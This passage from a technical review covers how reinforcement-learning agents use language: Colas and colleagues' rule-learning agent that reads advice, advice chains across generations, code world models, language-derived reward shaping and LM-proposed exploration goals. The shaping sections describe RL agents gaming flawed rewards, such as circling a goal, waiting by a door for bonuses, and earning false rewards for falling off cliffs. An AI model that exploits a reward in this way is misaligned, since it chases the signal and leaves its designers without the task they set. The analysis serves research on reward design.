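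Random changes would waste most of this effort, so the agent biases which changes it proposes. If it has seen an object move, it never proposes that the object is immovable. It also reuses the message by asking the LM multiple-choice questions about it, such as what happens to the player on contact with yellow, with "I don't know" among the options. It then averages the LM's probabilities with those of the ordinary proposals.

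The message "yellow kills you" shows why this helps. If the agent drew its 20 starting theories from the prior alone, there would be a 57 per cent chance that none contained the rule. The agent would then have no theory to favour when it received the message, until a random change produced one with the rule. Suppose instead that the LM answers "the player dies" with probability 0.95. Averaging this with the prior's 0.03 gives 0.49, so about ten of the 20 theories start with the rule. If yellow is harmless in the other ten, one resampling at odds of 7 to 1 raises the number with the rule to about 18.

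The algorithm, as Colas and colleagues print it, makes the agent more confident than Bayes' rule would. Each resampling applies the full posterior again to a population that already reflects it. If a theory should be favored 3 to 1 over a rival, it is favored 3 to 1 after one resampling and 9 to 1 after two, unless the changes in between restore the correct ratio. The test for keeping a change also doesn't correct for the LM's bias towards the rules in the message, so the advice is partly counted twice. As a result, the candidate theories can converge too early, which reduces the agent's curiosity because that curiosity depends on differences between the candidates.

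### Choosing what to touch

The agent's goals are collisions that it can cause, either by touching an object or by pushing or shooting something into it. Each possible collision gets a value for what it might teach and a value for what it might achieve. The learning value is

1 − (candidates that agree on the most common outcome) / (all candidates)

If yellow kills the player in 18 of the 20 theories, the learning value of touching yellow is 0.1. The message doesn't mention purple, and in about 15 of the 20 theories nothing would happen when the player touches it, so its learning value is 0.25. The achievement value comes from a fixed scale: 10 for a collision that contributes to winning, 8 for protecting something essential, 6 for creating a useful tool, 2 for collecting resources or rewards, and 0 for anything else. The agent adds the two values and picks goals at random, with probabilities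 proportional to the totals.

The learning value is always below 1, so it matters mainly while the agent has no idea how to win. Once the agent's best theory is that green is the winning colour, green is worth at least 10 and purple 0.25, and the agent tests purple only about 2 per cent of the time.

To reach a goal, the agent simulates sequences of ten actions under its most probable theory. It keeps the best sequences, replaces the actions after a random point in each, and repeats this for three generations. A sequence's score is the sum of the game's own rewards, up to 1 point for progress towards the goal, and 100 points for a win or minus 100 for a loss. If yellow is deadly in that theory, touching it earns at most 1 point for progress and loses 100, so the agent goes around it.

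The planner uses only the best theory, so the agent acts the same way whether it is 51 or 99 per cent sure that yellow kills, and however many lives it has left. By the threshold rule for testing a warning, a doubtful warning is worth testing early in a long game, but this agent will not test it on purpose while its best theory includes the danger. This explains why, in a game called avoidGeorge, it kept away from the harmless green blocks after the false warning. Its candidate theories mostly agreed, and the best one predicted that touching green would kill it. An accidental touch would probably have corrected the error at once, because a theory in which green kills gives almost no probability to surviving the contact.

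While carrying out a plan, the agent simulates the next three steps ten times to catch fatal surprises, such as a randomly moving enemy that has come closer. According to the formula in the appendix, it makes a new plan if all ten results are worse than the old plan's predicted value. This catches deaths that have become nearly certain but gives little protection against less certain ones, since the plan continues if even one simulation goes at least as well as predicted.

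When the game is over, the agent gives its best theory to the same LM and samples a message for the next player.

### Ten games with and without advice

Colas and colleagues tested people and the agent on ten games with four levels each. In beesAndBirds, players must reach a green square while avoiding deadly bees. In relational, they must push blocks together to create the blocks they need. In avoidGeorge, they must protect a group of citizens from an attacker. All objects appear as plain coloured squares, so players can't tell what an object does by looking at it.

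The experiment included 120 of the 122 people recruited, in three groups of 40. One group learned from play alone, the second also read a message from an earlier human player, and the third also read a message from the agent. Each person played five of the ten games, so each game had 20 players per group, and the agent had 20 runs per condition to match. The messages came from players who had learned the game without advice and who earned a bonus if their reader did well. Readers knew that a message might contain mistakes.

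The number of lives per game is unclear. Colas and colleagues give it as 15 in the participants' instructions and in their description of the design, but as 10 in their overview figure and results. The most likely explanation is that people had 15 lives and the analysis counts the first 10. The discrepancy affects any comparison with other work, because nAUC depends on the number of lives.

From play alone, the median person solved nine of the ten games and the agent solved all ten. An "oracle" version of the agent, which had the true rules from the start, solved most games in its first life, so the hard part for this agent is learning the rules. A double deep Q-network solved no level within ten lives. Given 2,000 episodes per game, it could solve the four games where rewards are frequent and lead toward the solution.

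Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. The gains in nAUC over play alone were:

| Learner | With a human's message | With the agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| The agent | +0.04 | +0.09 |

All four gains were statistically significant. The agent had less to gain than people because it learned faster without help. The difference between the two kinds of message was significant for the agent but not for people (p = 0.26), so the experiment does not show that the agent advises people better than other people do.

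Advice changed what learners did as well as how fast they finished. In avoidGeorge, relational, jaws and aliens, people and agents who had read a warning about a danger died from it 37 to 67 per cent less often. In relational, those who had read how to create tools found the essential combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster. In plaqueAttack, a game about defending bases, those who had read advice learned to revive their allies 43 to 62 per cent faster. Learners received messages at random, so better players could not have picked better advice. But a message that contains a warning probably contains other useful facts too, which may account for some of the benefit.

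Advice did little for people in aliens, missileCommand, plaqueAttack and portals, which require quick reactions that advice doesn't speed up. Colas and colleagues also list portals among the games where advice helped most, so its place here is doubtful. The agent gained little from human messages in relational, where people described the rules imprecisely, and in plaqueAttack, where they often left out things they had discovered.

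Messages that helped people also tended to help the agent, but the correlation between the two gains was only 0.17, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Colas and colleagues read the correlation as a sign that people and the agent share mechanisms for combining language with experience. It could equally arise because some messages contain more correct facts than others.

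### Why the agent learns best from itself

Human players wrote messages such as "take time to look for safe patterns" and "orange is like terminator". A person can use both remarks, but neither corresponds to a VGDL rule. The agent's messages, by contrast, describe the rules one at a time.

Colas and colleagues tested whether the human messages were worse because the players knew less by having the agent learn from recordings of human play and write the advice itself. Agents that read this advice scored 0.21 higher in nAUC than agents that read the players' own messages. Colas and colleagues conclude that the messages differ in style, not knowledge. That seems right, but the size of the gap is puzzling. When the adviser had played the games itself, its messages beat human ones by only 0.05, and one would not expect advice based on recordings of someone else's play to be better.

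The agent also has a simpler reason to prefer its own messages. It interprets advice by calculating how likely its LM would be to write that text from a specific set of instructions. The LM writes the agent's own messages in exactly this way, but for human messages the calculation is an approximation. Using a different LM to interpret the messages would show how much of the advantage depends on this match, and Colas and colleagues suggest comparing LM families in future work.

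They also removed the LM's multiple-choice answers from the search but kept the scoring of messages. This lowered nAUC by 0.058, leaving the agent 0.030 above play alone. The two figures sum to 0.088, the unrounded gain from the agent's own messages, so the test presumably used those messages. About two thirds of the benefit came from using the LM's answers to direct the search toward likely rules, and one third from the Bayesian scoring of what a speaker would have written. The scoring is more original, but someone building an agent with little computing time would do well to start with the LM's answers, particularly since Colas and colleagues say the scoring is the slowest step.

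### Passing knowledge down a chain

In the earlier tests, every adviser had finished with the game before writing. In a further test on all ten games, Colas and colleagues had ten agents play one after another with only two lives each, and each agent read the message of the one before it. In the games preconditions and aliens, the first generation already mastered the game. In the other eight, later generations scored between 0.44 and 0.57 higher in nAUC than the first, and agents almost fully mastered some games by the second generation.

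This is a harsh test of the assumption that advisers know the true rules, since an agent with two lives often doesn't. A VGDL theory has an entry for every pair of colours, including pairs that have never touched. The agent writes its message from one theory without saying how sure it is, so the next agent can mistake a guess for a fact. The chains improved anyway, which suggests that most errors were either harmless or discovered in play.

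In the games relational and plaqueAttack, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One wrong push in relational can make a level unwinnable, so two lives leave little room for error, even for an agent with the right rules. Players can win plaqueAttack by shooting the attackers or by retaking damaged bases, so a message that covers only one strategy can steer the next players away from the other.

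Colas and colleagues modelled this test on an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues arranged 80 participants in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives per game and could edit the message from the previous player before passing it on. The first generation won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before. Players also needed fewer key presses per level as the chains went on.

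The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Early players mostly wrote down what to avoid, what to reach and how things worked, while general strategies became more common later. Statements about concrete rules and concrete actions went with the largest gains for the next player. Admissions of ignorance had no clear effect, and neither did length in itself. (An earlier LM, GPT-3, sorted the sentences into these categories and agreed with human coders 78.5 per cent of the time.)

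Human chains also collapsed at times, with someone failing the first level right after a player who had beaten the whole game. The next person often recovered immediately, because the earlier text was still there. Players who did badly made fewer edits, so they tended to leave good advice alone. Colas and colleagues' agents lack this protection because each one writes a new message from its own best theory. Anything it misread or failed to turn into a rule is lost to the rest of the chain. Letting agents edit the old message would be a simple change to try.

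Later generations in the agent chains did better than a single agent with two lives, but the whole chain had 20 lives, so a fairer comparison is with one learner who has just as many. Tessler and colleagues made this comparison for people, using data from Tsividis and colleagues on solo players with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average solo player after about the same number of lives. This was despite each new person in a chain having to start again from the first level, while solo players continued from the level they had reached. A few sentences were therefore enough to pass on most of what mattered from two lives of play.

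### How much the agent knew in advance

The agent searches for rules in VGDL, the language the games are written in, so the true rules are always among its candidates. It has to work out which colour of object plays which role, but it never has to invent the idea of a portal or of an object that chases another. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't know whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit the agent's hypotheses less closely.

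The prompts also include hints about how players' English corresponds to VGDL. For example, the instructions for the multiple-choice questions explain that "collect white" can mean that white is a resource, and that a player who must protect purple loses when all the purple objects are gone. Someone had to work out these correspondences in advance, and would have to do so again for an agent in a different kind of environment.

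People had some help of this sort too. Before playing, they read that winning could mean removing all objects of certain colours, reaching an object or surviving long enough. They also knew about keys, enemies and doors from past experience, though the plain squares hid most of the cues.

The agent also had its list of objects, while people had to pick them out on the screen. With flat coloured squares this is probably a small advantage, and time to think is likely to matter more. People played at 20 frames per second. The agent was limited to five moves per second of game time, to imitate human reactions, but a run took at least an hour of computing, so the game must have paused while it planned. In avoidGeorge, which requires fast planning, the median agent finished all four levels and the median person finished none, partly because the agent had more time to think.

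The comparison left out older language-trained RL agents, so the only other program that could read advice was an LM-only agent. It used the same LM as Colas and colleagues' own agent, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with a scratch pad and instructions to reason before each move. It never solved more than one level of any game, and human advice didn't significantly help it. Because both agents used the same LM, the comparison is a fair way to show what the explicit theories add, but it is much weaker evidence about what LM agents can do in general. Colas and colleagues expected that longer runs would not help, because the LM had persistent trouble inferring rules and carrying out plans. Work on world models written in ordinary programming languages shows that newer LMs have much less of that trouble.

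### From a rule language to Python

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had an LM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the whole game as a Python program instead of using a special rule language. The LM receives the written rules and the records of five games played with random moves. It must write functions for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and the end of the game. Every recorded move becomes an automatic test. When the program fails a test, the LM receives the error report and writes a new version, until all tests pass or it reaches a set limit. A standard planner then uses the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

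They tried this on ten board and card games, four of which they invented so that the LM couldn't have seen them. The LM produced a correct program for each of the five games without hidden information. In nine of the ten games, the planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The LM's worst program was for the card game gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls to the LM, that program still predicted fewer than 80 per cent of unseen moves correctly.

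This method puts the written rules, which are complete and correct, directly into the prompt. The agent never computes how probable the text would be under different programs. If a sentence conflicts with a recorded move, the failed test will push the LM to overrule the sentence, but the LM accepts any sentence that the recorded moves don't test.

Tests from random play can also miss rare rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the approach on noughts and crosses and Connect Four, confirms that it beats an LM choosing moves directly, and argues that accuracy on random games does not guarantee good play. If a rule applies on one move in a thousand and the five recorded games contain 200 moves, there is an 82 per cent chance that no test involves the rule. A program without the rule would then pass every test but could still lose to an opponent who uses it. The text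 would be the agent's only source for the rule, so a misreading would also go unnoticed.

Other agents write their programs without any text about the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested an LM that can write and run code on puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent received templates for the program and tools for checking it, but nothing about any particular game. As it plays, it writes a Python model of each game, checks that the model reproduces everything it has seen so far, and simplifies the code from time to time. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 of the 25 public games.

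*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), a follow-up, casts some doubt on the role of the program. It compared agents that had to maintain such a program with one that only had to keep its theory of the game in words, though all of them could write small throwaway scripts. With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept its theory in words did better than the one that only had to maintain a program. An agent that also simplified its program and checked it against past observations came first in every setting, but it used far more computing. A stronger LM often made more difference than any of these requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, even the agent with a theory in words finished every public level, in 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. That LM was released after the games, so its training data may have included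 them, and Rodionov has no results on unseen games. The games also advance only when the player acts, unlike Colas and colleagues' faster ones. Still, the old LM-only baseline is no longer evidence that an LM agent cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

A builder today therefore doesn't need to supply a list of possible rules, at least for small games on a grid or a board. The agent still needs an interface that defines what counts as a state, an action and a reward. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that world models in code are easy to check and reuse but have to be built separately for each environment.

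An agent that models the game in Python would still need to weigh advice as Colas and colleagues' method does, because a message from another player is partial and sometimes wrong. Lehrach and colleagues' agent reads a full rulebook and Rodionov's reads nothing about the game, so neither has to weigh such messages. Colas and colleagues name Python as a next step, and much of their method would carry over. An agent can replay its experience in a Python program, and an LM can estimate how probable a message would be given a description of that program. The search would need more work, because VGDL offers a short list of rules to change and to ask the LM about, while a Python program can be changed in endless ways, most of which break it. The agent would need the LM to propose whole edits, and it would need a new prior, perhaps based on the length of the program. It would also have to keep several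 different programs, because it uses the disagreements between their predictions to choose which object to touch next.

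## Turning instructions into rewards

Advice helps Colas and colleagues' agent by changing its beliefs about explicit rules. A model-free agent has no such rules, but it learns from reward, so its builder can turn an instruction into extra reward. Reward shaping adds rewards to the task's own to guide learning. Language reward shaping derives those added rewards from text.

The extra reward matters most when the task itself rarely gives one. In one room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump to a rope and then to a platform, jump over a rolling skull, fetch a key and carry it back to a door. An agent that gets a reward only at the door will hardly ever get there by random moves. With written directions, the builder can reward the agent along the way.

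### Matching behaviour to each step

The usual procedure has three parts:

1. Someone splits the instruction into steps, such as "go down the ladder" and "walk right on the conveyor belt".
2. A trained model compares the agent's recent behaviour with the current step and gives a score for how well they match.
3. The agent receives the task reward plus this score. Once the score passes a threshold, the next step becomes the current one.

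Some of these models convert the behaviour and the sentence into two vectors (lists of numbers) and measure their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 if the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Others are classifiers that estimate the probability that a stretch of play matches a sentence.

In 2019, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney built a system called LEARN, which they trained on three-second clips of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, each described in one sentence by a crowd worker. LEARN then rewarded an agent according to how well its actions matched an instruction. On 15 tasks from the game, agents with these rewards succeeded 60 per cent more often on average than agents without language, for the same amount of interaction. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended LEARN to video and reports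 that its agents completed 15 tasks from the game even more often.

### Rewards from a game manual

Few tasks come with step-by-step directions, but many games have a manual. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Read and Reward that derives rewards from the official manuals of Atari games. These manuals are two or three pages long, which was too long for the language models used, so a small model first picks out passages that answer set questions, such as what the objective is and what happens when the player hits a ghost. A larger model then uses these answers to judge whether a player who wants to win should hit a ghost. If it scores "yes" above "no", the agent receives 5 extra points each time it touches a ghost. Otherwise, it loses 5 points each time.

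Wu and colleagues added these rewards to four existing RL methods. They also made three games harder by withholding the score until the end of each game. The final scores were:

| RL method | Tennis, without → with manual | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

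A short description from Wikipedia worked exactly as well as the official manual. (One entry in a second table, which gives statistics over three runs, is doubtful because it lists a score of −4.5 for A2C with the manual in Breakout, a game that never subtracts points.) When the games gave points as usual, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final score, so the large gains depend on the artificial delay.

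Wu and colleagues also report that in Breakout, Agent57 with the manual needed 112 times fewer steps to reach the performance it had after a million steps without the manual. The speed-up was only 2 times in Ms. Pac-Man and 1.67 times in Tennis. Their paper is inconsistent about whether these runs used the delayed score. If they did, the Breakout figure means little, because Agent57 had learned almost nothing without the manual, so there was little to match.

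Read and Reward also had help with grounding, because in these three games it took the positions of objects from the game's memory. It worked from the screen image only in a fourth game, Skiing, where it did 60 per cent better than random play and also beat plain A2C. The best existing agents still scored much higher, but they had far more practice. Read and Reward sometimes missed a flag next to the skier, or mistook the skier and a tree for a single object, and then gave no reward or penalty.

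Read and Reward gives each object one fixed value, which is too simple for some rules. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are deadly until the player eats an energy pill, and then for a short time the player can eat them for points. The system subtracts 5 from the agent's reward for touching a ghost in either case. In Tennis, a bonus for every hit would also favour prolonging rallies over winning them. The scores are at least consistent with this, since no agent did better than a draw.

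### Rewards written as code

An LM can also write the reward as a program. It receives a description of the task and a list of the environment's variables, such as the positions of the agent and the door, and writes a function that computes a reward from those variables. Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems from 2023, do this for simulated robots. Eureka has the LM write several candidate functions, trains a policy with each one, and gives the LM the results so it can write better functions.

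A program can calculate the distance to a door exactly, whereas a matching model has to judge it from images. A person can also read the program and find mistakes in it. But the environment must provide the variables the program uses, and a real robot often has to estimate them from a camera.

Training a policy on each candidate reward function lets experience correct the language model, provided the builder compares the policies by how often they complete the task. If the builder compares them by the rewards they collect, the builder will pick whichever function gives out the most reward. Testing sixteen candidates in each of five rounds takes 80 training runs, and anyone reporting sample efficiency should count all of them.

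### When the bonus is worth more than the task

Suppose an instruction includes the step "go to the door", and the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 for every step it spends beside the door. Finishing the task earns a reward of 1. An agent that waits beside the door for 100 steps collects 10. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, those bonuses are worth about 6.3, so an agent that maximises its return will stay at the door. More training won't help, because the agent has already learned the behaviour that earns the most reward.

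This also happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

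The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced such failures to the form of the bonus. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves.

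In the door example, let the potential be 1 beside the door and 0 everywhere else. The agent receives 0.99 when it arrives, pays 0.01 for each further step it waits there, and pays 1 when it leaves. If it waits for one step, the discounted sum is

0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.99² × 1 = 0

The same cancellation happens on every path. When one adds up the discounted bonuses, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the two ends remain. For a path of T moves from s_0 to s_T, the total is

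γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does. With a nonzero final potential, the agent could still increase its total by choosing where the episode ends. Ng and colleagues' theorem also covers chance outcomes. The best return available after action a in state s changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in that state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

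The theorem concerns what the agent will eventually learn, not how fast. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for agents that keep a table of values, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. An agent with shaping and an agent with these initial estimates make identical updates and, under the usual rules for choosing actions, behave identically. A potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. The agent has little left to learn if the guess is good, but it has to unlearn a bad one. Wiewiora warns that if the estimates are set too low, the agent can take extremely long to find the goal for the first time.

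For an instruction with several steps, the potential can depend on how many steps the agent has completed. One of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, as Klassen describes it, was a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. With n flags collected, the potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is the estimated number of steps needed to go straight to the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The third flag earns nothing until the agent has the first two.

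The potential is a function of the state only if the state includes n. A score for the last few seconds of play does not meet this condition by itself, so the builder has to turn it into a record of completed steps. A mistaken match then puts a false entry in the record. The agent eventually loses the false bonus, but it may have spent a long time looking for the wrong thing.

### The Montezuma's Revenge experiments

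In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argue that language rewards had looked good mainly because researchers compared them with weak agents. They tested this in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, using instructions from game forums. The basic agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training a policy. A stronger one added random network distillation (RND), which gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

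One language reward came from a model that Huang and colleagues trained on 5,000 annotated clips. To separate errors in such a model from problems with the method, they also simulated three language rewards by comparing the agent's states and actions with recorded target routes:

- Rule 1 is the ideal case. It pays 1 for completing a step of the instruction exactly, and only in the right order.
- Rule 2 also pays 0.5 for a partial match, for example the right action in the wrong place, but keeps the order.
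- Rule 3 pays for partial matches too, and in any order.

They measured the area under the learning curve (AUC), defined here as accumulated wins divided by the number of training episodes, so the values are not comparable with Colas and colleagues' nAUC. They trained each agent ten times in each room.

| Agent | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Average AUC | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
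| PPO alone | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0% |
| PPO + curiosity | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO + curiosity + learned language reward | 0.174 | failed | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| PPO + curiosity + Rule 1 | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO + curiosity + Rule 2 | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO + curiosity + Rule 3 | 0.152 | failed | failed | 0.051 | 16.7% |

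Without curiosity, PPO never reached the goal on its own, but with the Rule 1 reward it always did in room A2, with an AUC of 0.287. The curiosity bonus alone, which uses no language, reached an AUC of 0.633 in the same room. Language was therefore not necessary for success there, which a test of only the first two agents would not have shown.

Adding the learned language reward to the curious agent cut its average AUC from 0.550 to 0.069. Partial matches may explain the drop, since they alone lowered the AUC to 0.183 in tests with simulated rewards. Under Rule 3, the agent in room A2 kept returning to a door near the starting point to earn the reward for the last step, "walk through the door on the left", even though it didn't have the key.

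The potential-based guarantee did not prevent this. Huang and colleagues argue that a reward for progress through an instruction is potential-based in principle, with the number of completed steps as the potential. But in their settings the language reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the agent never loses reward it has already earned. They ensured that a complete match earned more in total than any partial one, so the right route was still the best policy, but the agent seldom found it because an easier source of reward was nearby.

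A matching model can produce many false rewards even if it does fairly well in tests. Huang and colleagues' best classifier recognised 80 per cent of matching clips, but its balanced accuracy of 70 per cent implies that it also accepted 40 per cent of the clips that did not match. Suppose only 5 clips in 100 fulfil the current step during training. The classifier would then reward 4 clips correctly and 38 by mistake, so about nine rewards in ten would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false rewards but also miss more of the clips that match.

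Even the ideal reward did not clearly succeed. Most of its gain in the average came from room A1. It made no real difference in B3, and in A2 it was significantly slower than curiosity alone, at 0.571 against 0.633. The instructions for A2 say to climb down the ladder, but the agent using curiosity alone found it could jump straight off the cliff. An instruction describes one route, and rewarding that route draws the agent away from others that work just as well or better. If twenty routes lead to the key and the text describes one, the agent gets more guidance but is rewarded for following only one of the twenty.

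When Huang and colleagues left some intermediate steps out of the instructions, the agent learned about as fast as before, since it could work out how to get from one rewarded point to the next. But when they removed all the actions and kept only the places, it learned more slowly and less predictably.

Huang and colleagues also describe conditions in which language rewards could still be worth using. One is an easy task, and their example is room A1. However, only the ideal reward clearly helped there, and the curiosity-only agent did worse in A1 than in either of the other rooms. The instructions for A1 include waiting for laser gates to switch off. A curiosity bonus doesn't encourage waiting, because standing still reveals nothing new. This may explain the gain from the ideal reward better than the room's easiness does.

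They also expect false rewards to do less harm when the agent has few possible actions. Where free exploration is dangerous or expensive, even a flawed language reward may be better than curiosity, because an agent that keeps to a known route tries fewer harmful things. A language reward may also be better for tasks that require repeating an action, since seeking novelty doesn't help there. They suggest using text that covers nearly all the good solutions, such as a manual or a strategy guide, so that an agent following it misses few of them.

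### Later work on false rewards

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by the same three researchers and a fourth, tested the finding on more games and with other models. The tests used Montezuma's Revenge, the two-dimensional survival game Crafter, and a long navigation task in the grid world Minigrid. The researchers tried two language rewards built on vision-language models, which relate images or video to text. Pixl2R uses only the current frame, while ELLM− uses changes over time. The system ELLM− comes from has an LM propose goals, but here the agent received fixed expert instructions. The researchers also used a newer curiosity bonus, DEIR.

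| Agent | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| PPO + curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PPO + Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PPO + ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PPO + curiosity + Pixl2R | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| PPO + curiosity + ELLM− | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| PPO + curiosity + filtered Pixl2R | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| PPO + curiosity + filtered ELLM− | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

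Averaged over the three games, the two agents trained with a language reward but no curiosity scored 49 and 41 per cent below the curious agent. Both did worse than PPO alone in every game. Adding a language reward to curiosity cancelled much of curiosity's benefit in Minigrid and all of it in Crafter.

To find out why, Huang, Liu and colleagues gave the models stretches of play that clearly failed the instruction. They reversed the play, put a "not" into the sentence, swapped the order of two steps or cut one off. The models still gave high scores. Cosine similarity depends heavily on shared words, so such a model can score "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as similar although the results are very different. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

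The filtered rewards in the last two rows come from a method called BiMI, which pays

max(1 − p, 0) if the match score exceeds a high threshold, and 0 otherwise

The agent receives the bonus only once for each step of the instruction, so it cannot increase its reward by repeating the same behaviour. The threshold is set so that a fixed share of example real matches passes. The bonus falls as p rises, where p is how often the model detected that step in the previous round of training. This is because a step that seems to happen constantly is probably a false detection. If the model detected "climb the ladder" 30 per cent of the time, the bonus drops to 0.7.

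In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with both the filter and curiosity scored 53 to 60 per cent higher than agents with curiosity alone. In Minigrid the gain was at most 4 per cent. In Crafter the filtered agents still scored far below agents with curiosity alone, and even below PPO with no extra reward. Filtering therefore makes language rewards useful in some games, but adding them can still hurt performance in others.

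Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude that false rewards do more harm than missing ones. They took a perfect reward and either removed some of its bonuses or added small bonuses of 0.1 at random places, and the added bonuses hurt more. The comparison is not quite even, because they varied both errors by percentage. A map has many more places than an instruction has steps, so 10 per cent of the places means far more errors than 10 per cent of the steps.

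Their explanation is that a false reward makes a state look better than it is. Wiewiora warned about estimates that are too low, since optimistic ones can speed up the search for a goal. Both can be true because an agent can correct an initial estimate that is too high. When it visits the state and finds no reward, it lowers the estimate and moves on. But if a faulty model rewards the agent there in every new episode, the visits confirm the estimate.

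Newer models still give false rewards. In *VLAW* (2026), a method for improving robot policies, a vision-language model judges from 16 frames whether each attempt succeeded. When asked for a plain yes or no, the model was too optimistic, even after fine-tuning. *VLAW* therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes in a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts. *VLAW* does not test whether the robot would have learned faster from curiosity, so the evidence that language rewards can be worse than no language still comes from games and from one group of researchers.

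## Using language to choose what to try next

A reward derived from text affects an agent only after the agent does something that earns it. Language can also influence the agent earlier, by changing which actions it tries. If the task's own reward stays the same, a bad suggestion wastes attempts but does not make the wrong behaviour rewarding.

In a hard task, an agent spends most of its practice finding the first success. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 0.25^10, or about once in a million tries. After the first success, learning can be quick by comparison. Even with the slow value updates from the grid game, about ten successes along the same route would carry the reward back to the start.

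Now suppose that advice raises the probability of each correct choice to 0.7. The agent then succeeds about once in 35 tries. Each choice is 2.8 times as likely to be right, which makes ten correct choices in a row about 30,000 times as likely. If one hint is wrong and leaves the needed action at 0.1, the agent succeeds about once in 250 tries, still about 4,000 times as often as with no advice. If that hint excludes the needed action, the agent never succeeds. Fairly poor advice can therefore still help, provided it never rules an action out completely.

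### Bonuses for goals that an LM proposes

The loosest way to use an LM is to let it suggest goals and give the agent a bonus for reaching them. ELLM (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives an LM a text description of the agent's situation and asks it for sensible things to do next. The agent gets a bonus when a description of what it has just done resembles one of these suggestions. If it ignores a silly suggestion, it loses only the bonus. But as with other language rewards, the agent can get the bonus for doing something similar to a suggestion without achieving it.

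*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared ELLM with plain PPO in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and the score is a kind of average that gives extra credit for rare achievements. After 5 million steps, ELLM scored 28.4 and PPO scored 24.8, but PPO's score varied so much between its five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

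Querying the LM every 200 steps took about 25,000 rounds of queries over training and cut the speed from 13,530 steps per second to 90.

### Goals for a lower-level policy

Qi and colleagues avoid most of these queries by having the LM write a program that picks the goals. The program reads a description of the current state and returns up to three weighted goals, which the policy receives as extra input. The LM revises the weights only every 2 million steps. It also lists the actions that suit each goal, and the agent stores each list so the LM has to produce it only once.

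This list becomes a mask that blocks all other actions, which could include one the agent needs. To prevent this, the mask lets unlisted actions through with a probability that changes during training. All actions are allowed at the start. The mask then tightens until it is strict 40 per cent of the way through training, loosens again, and has no effect for the last fifth.

| Version, after 10 million steps | Score |
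|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9 |
| No mask | 40.0 |
| Mask always strict | 38.5 |
| Goals without weights | 35.3 |

The strict mask helped early in training, but the full method later overtook it. By the end, the strict mask was no better than no mask, and possibly worse. This fits the arithmetic above, since one wrongly blocked action can make a whole chain of achievements unreachable.

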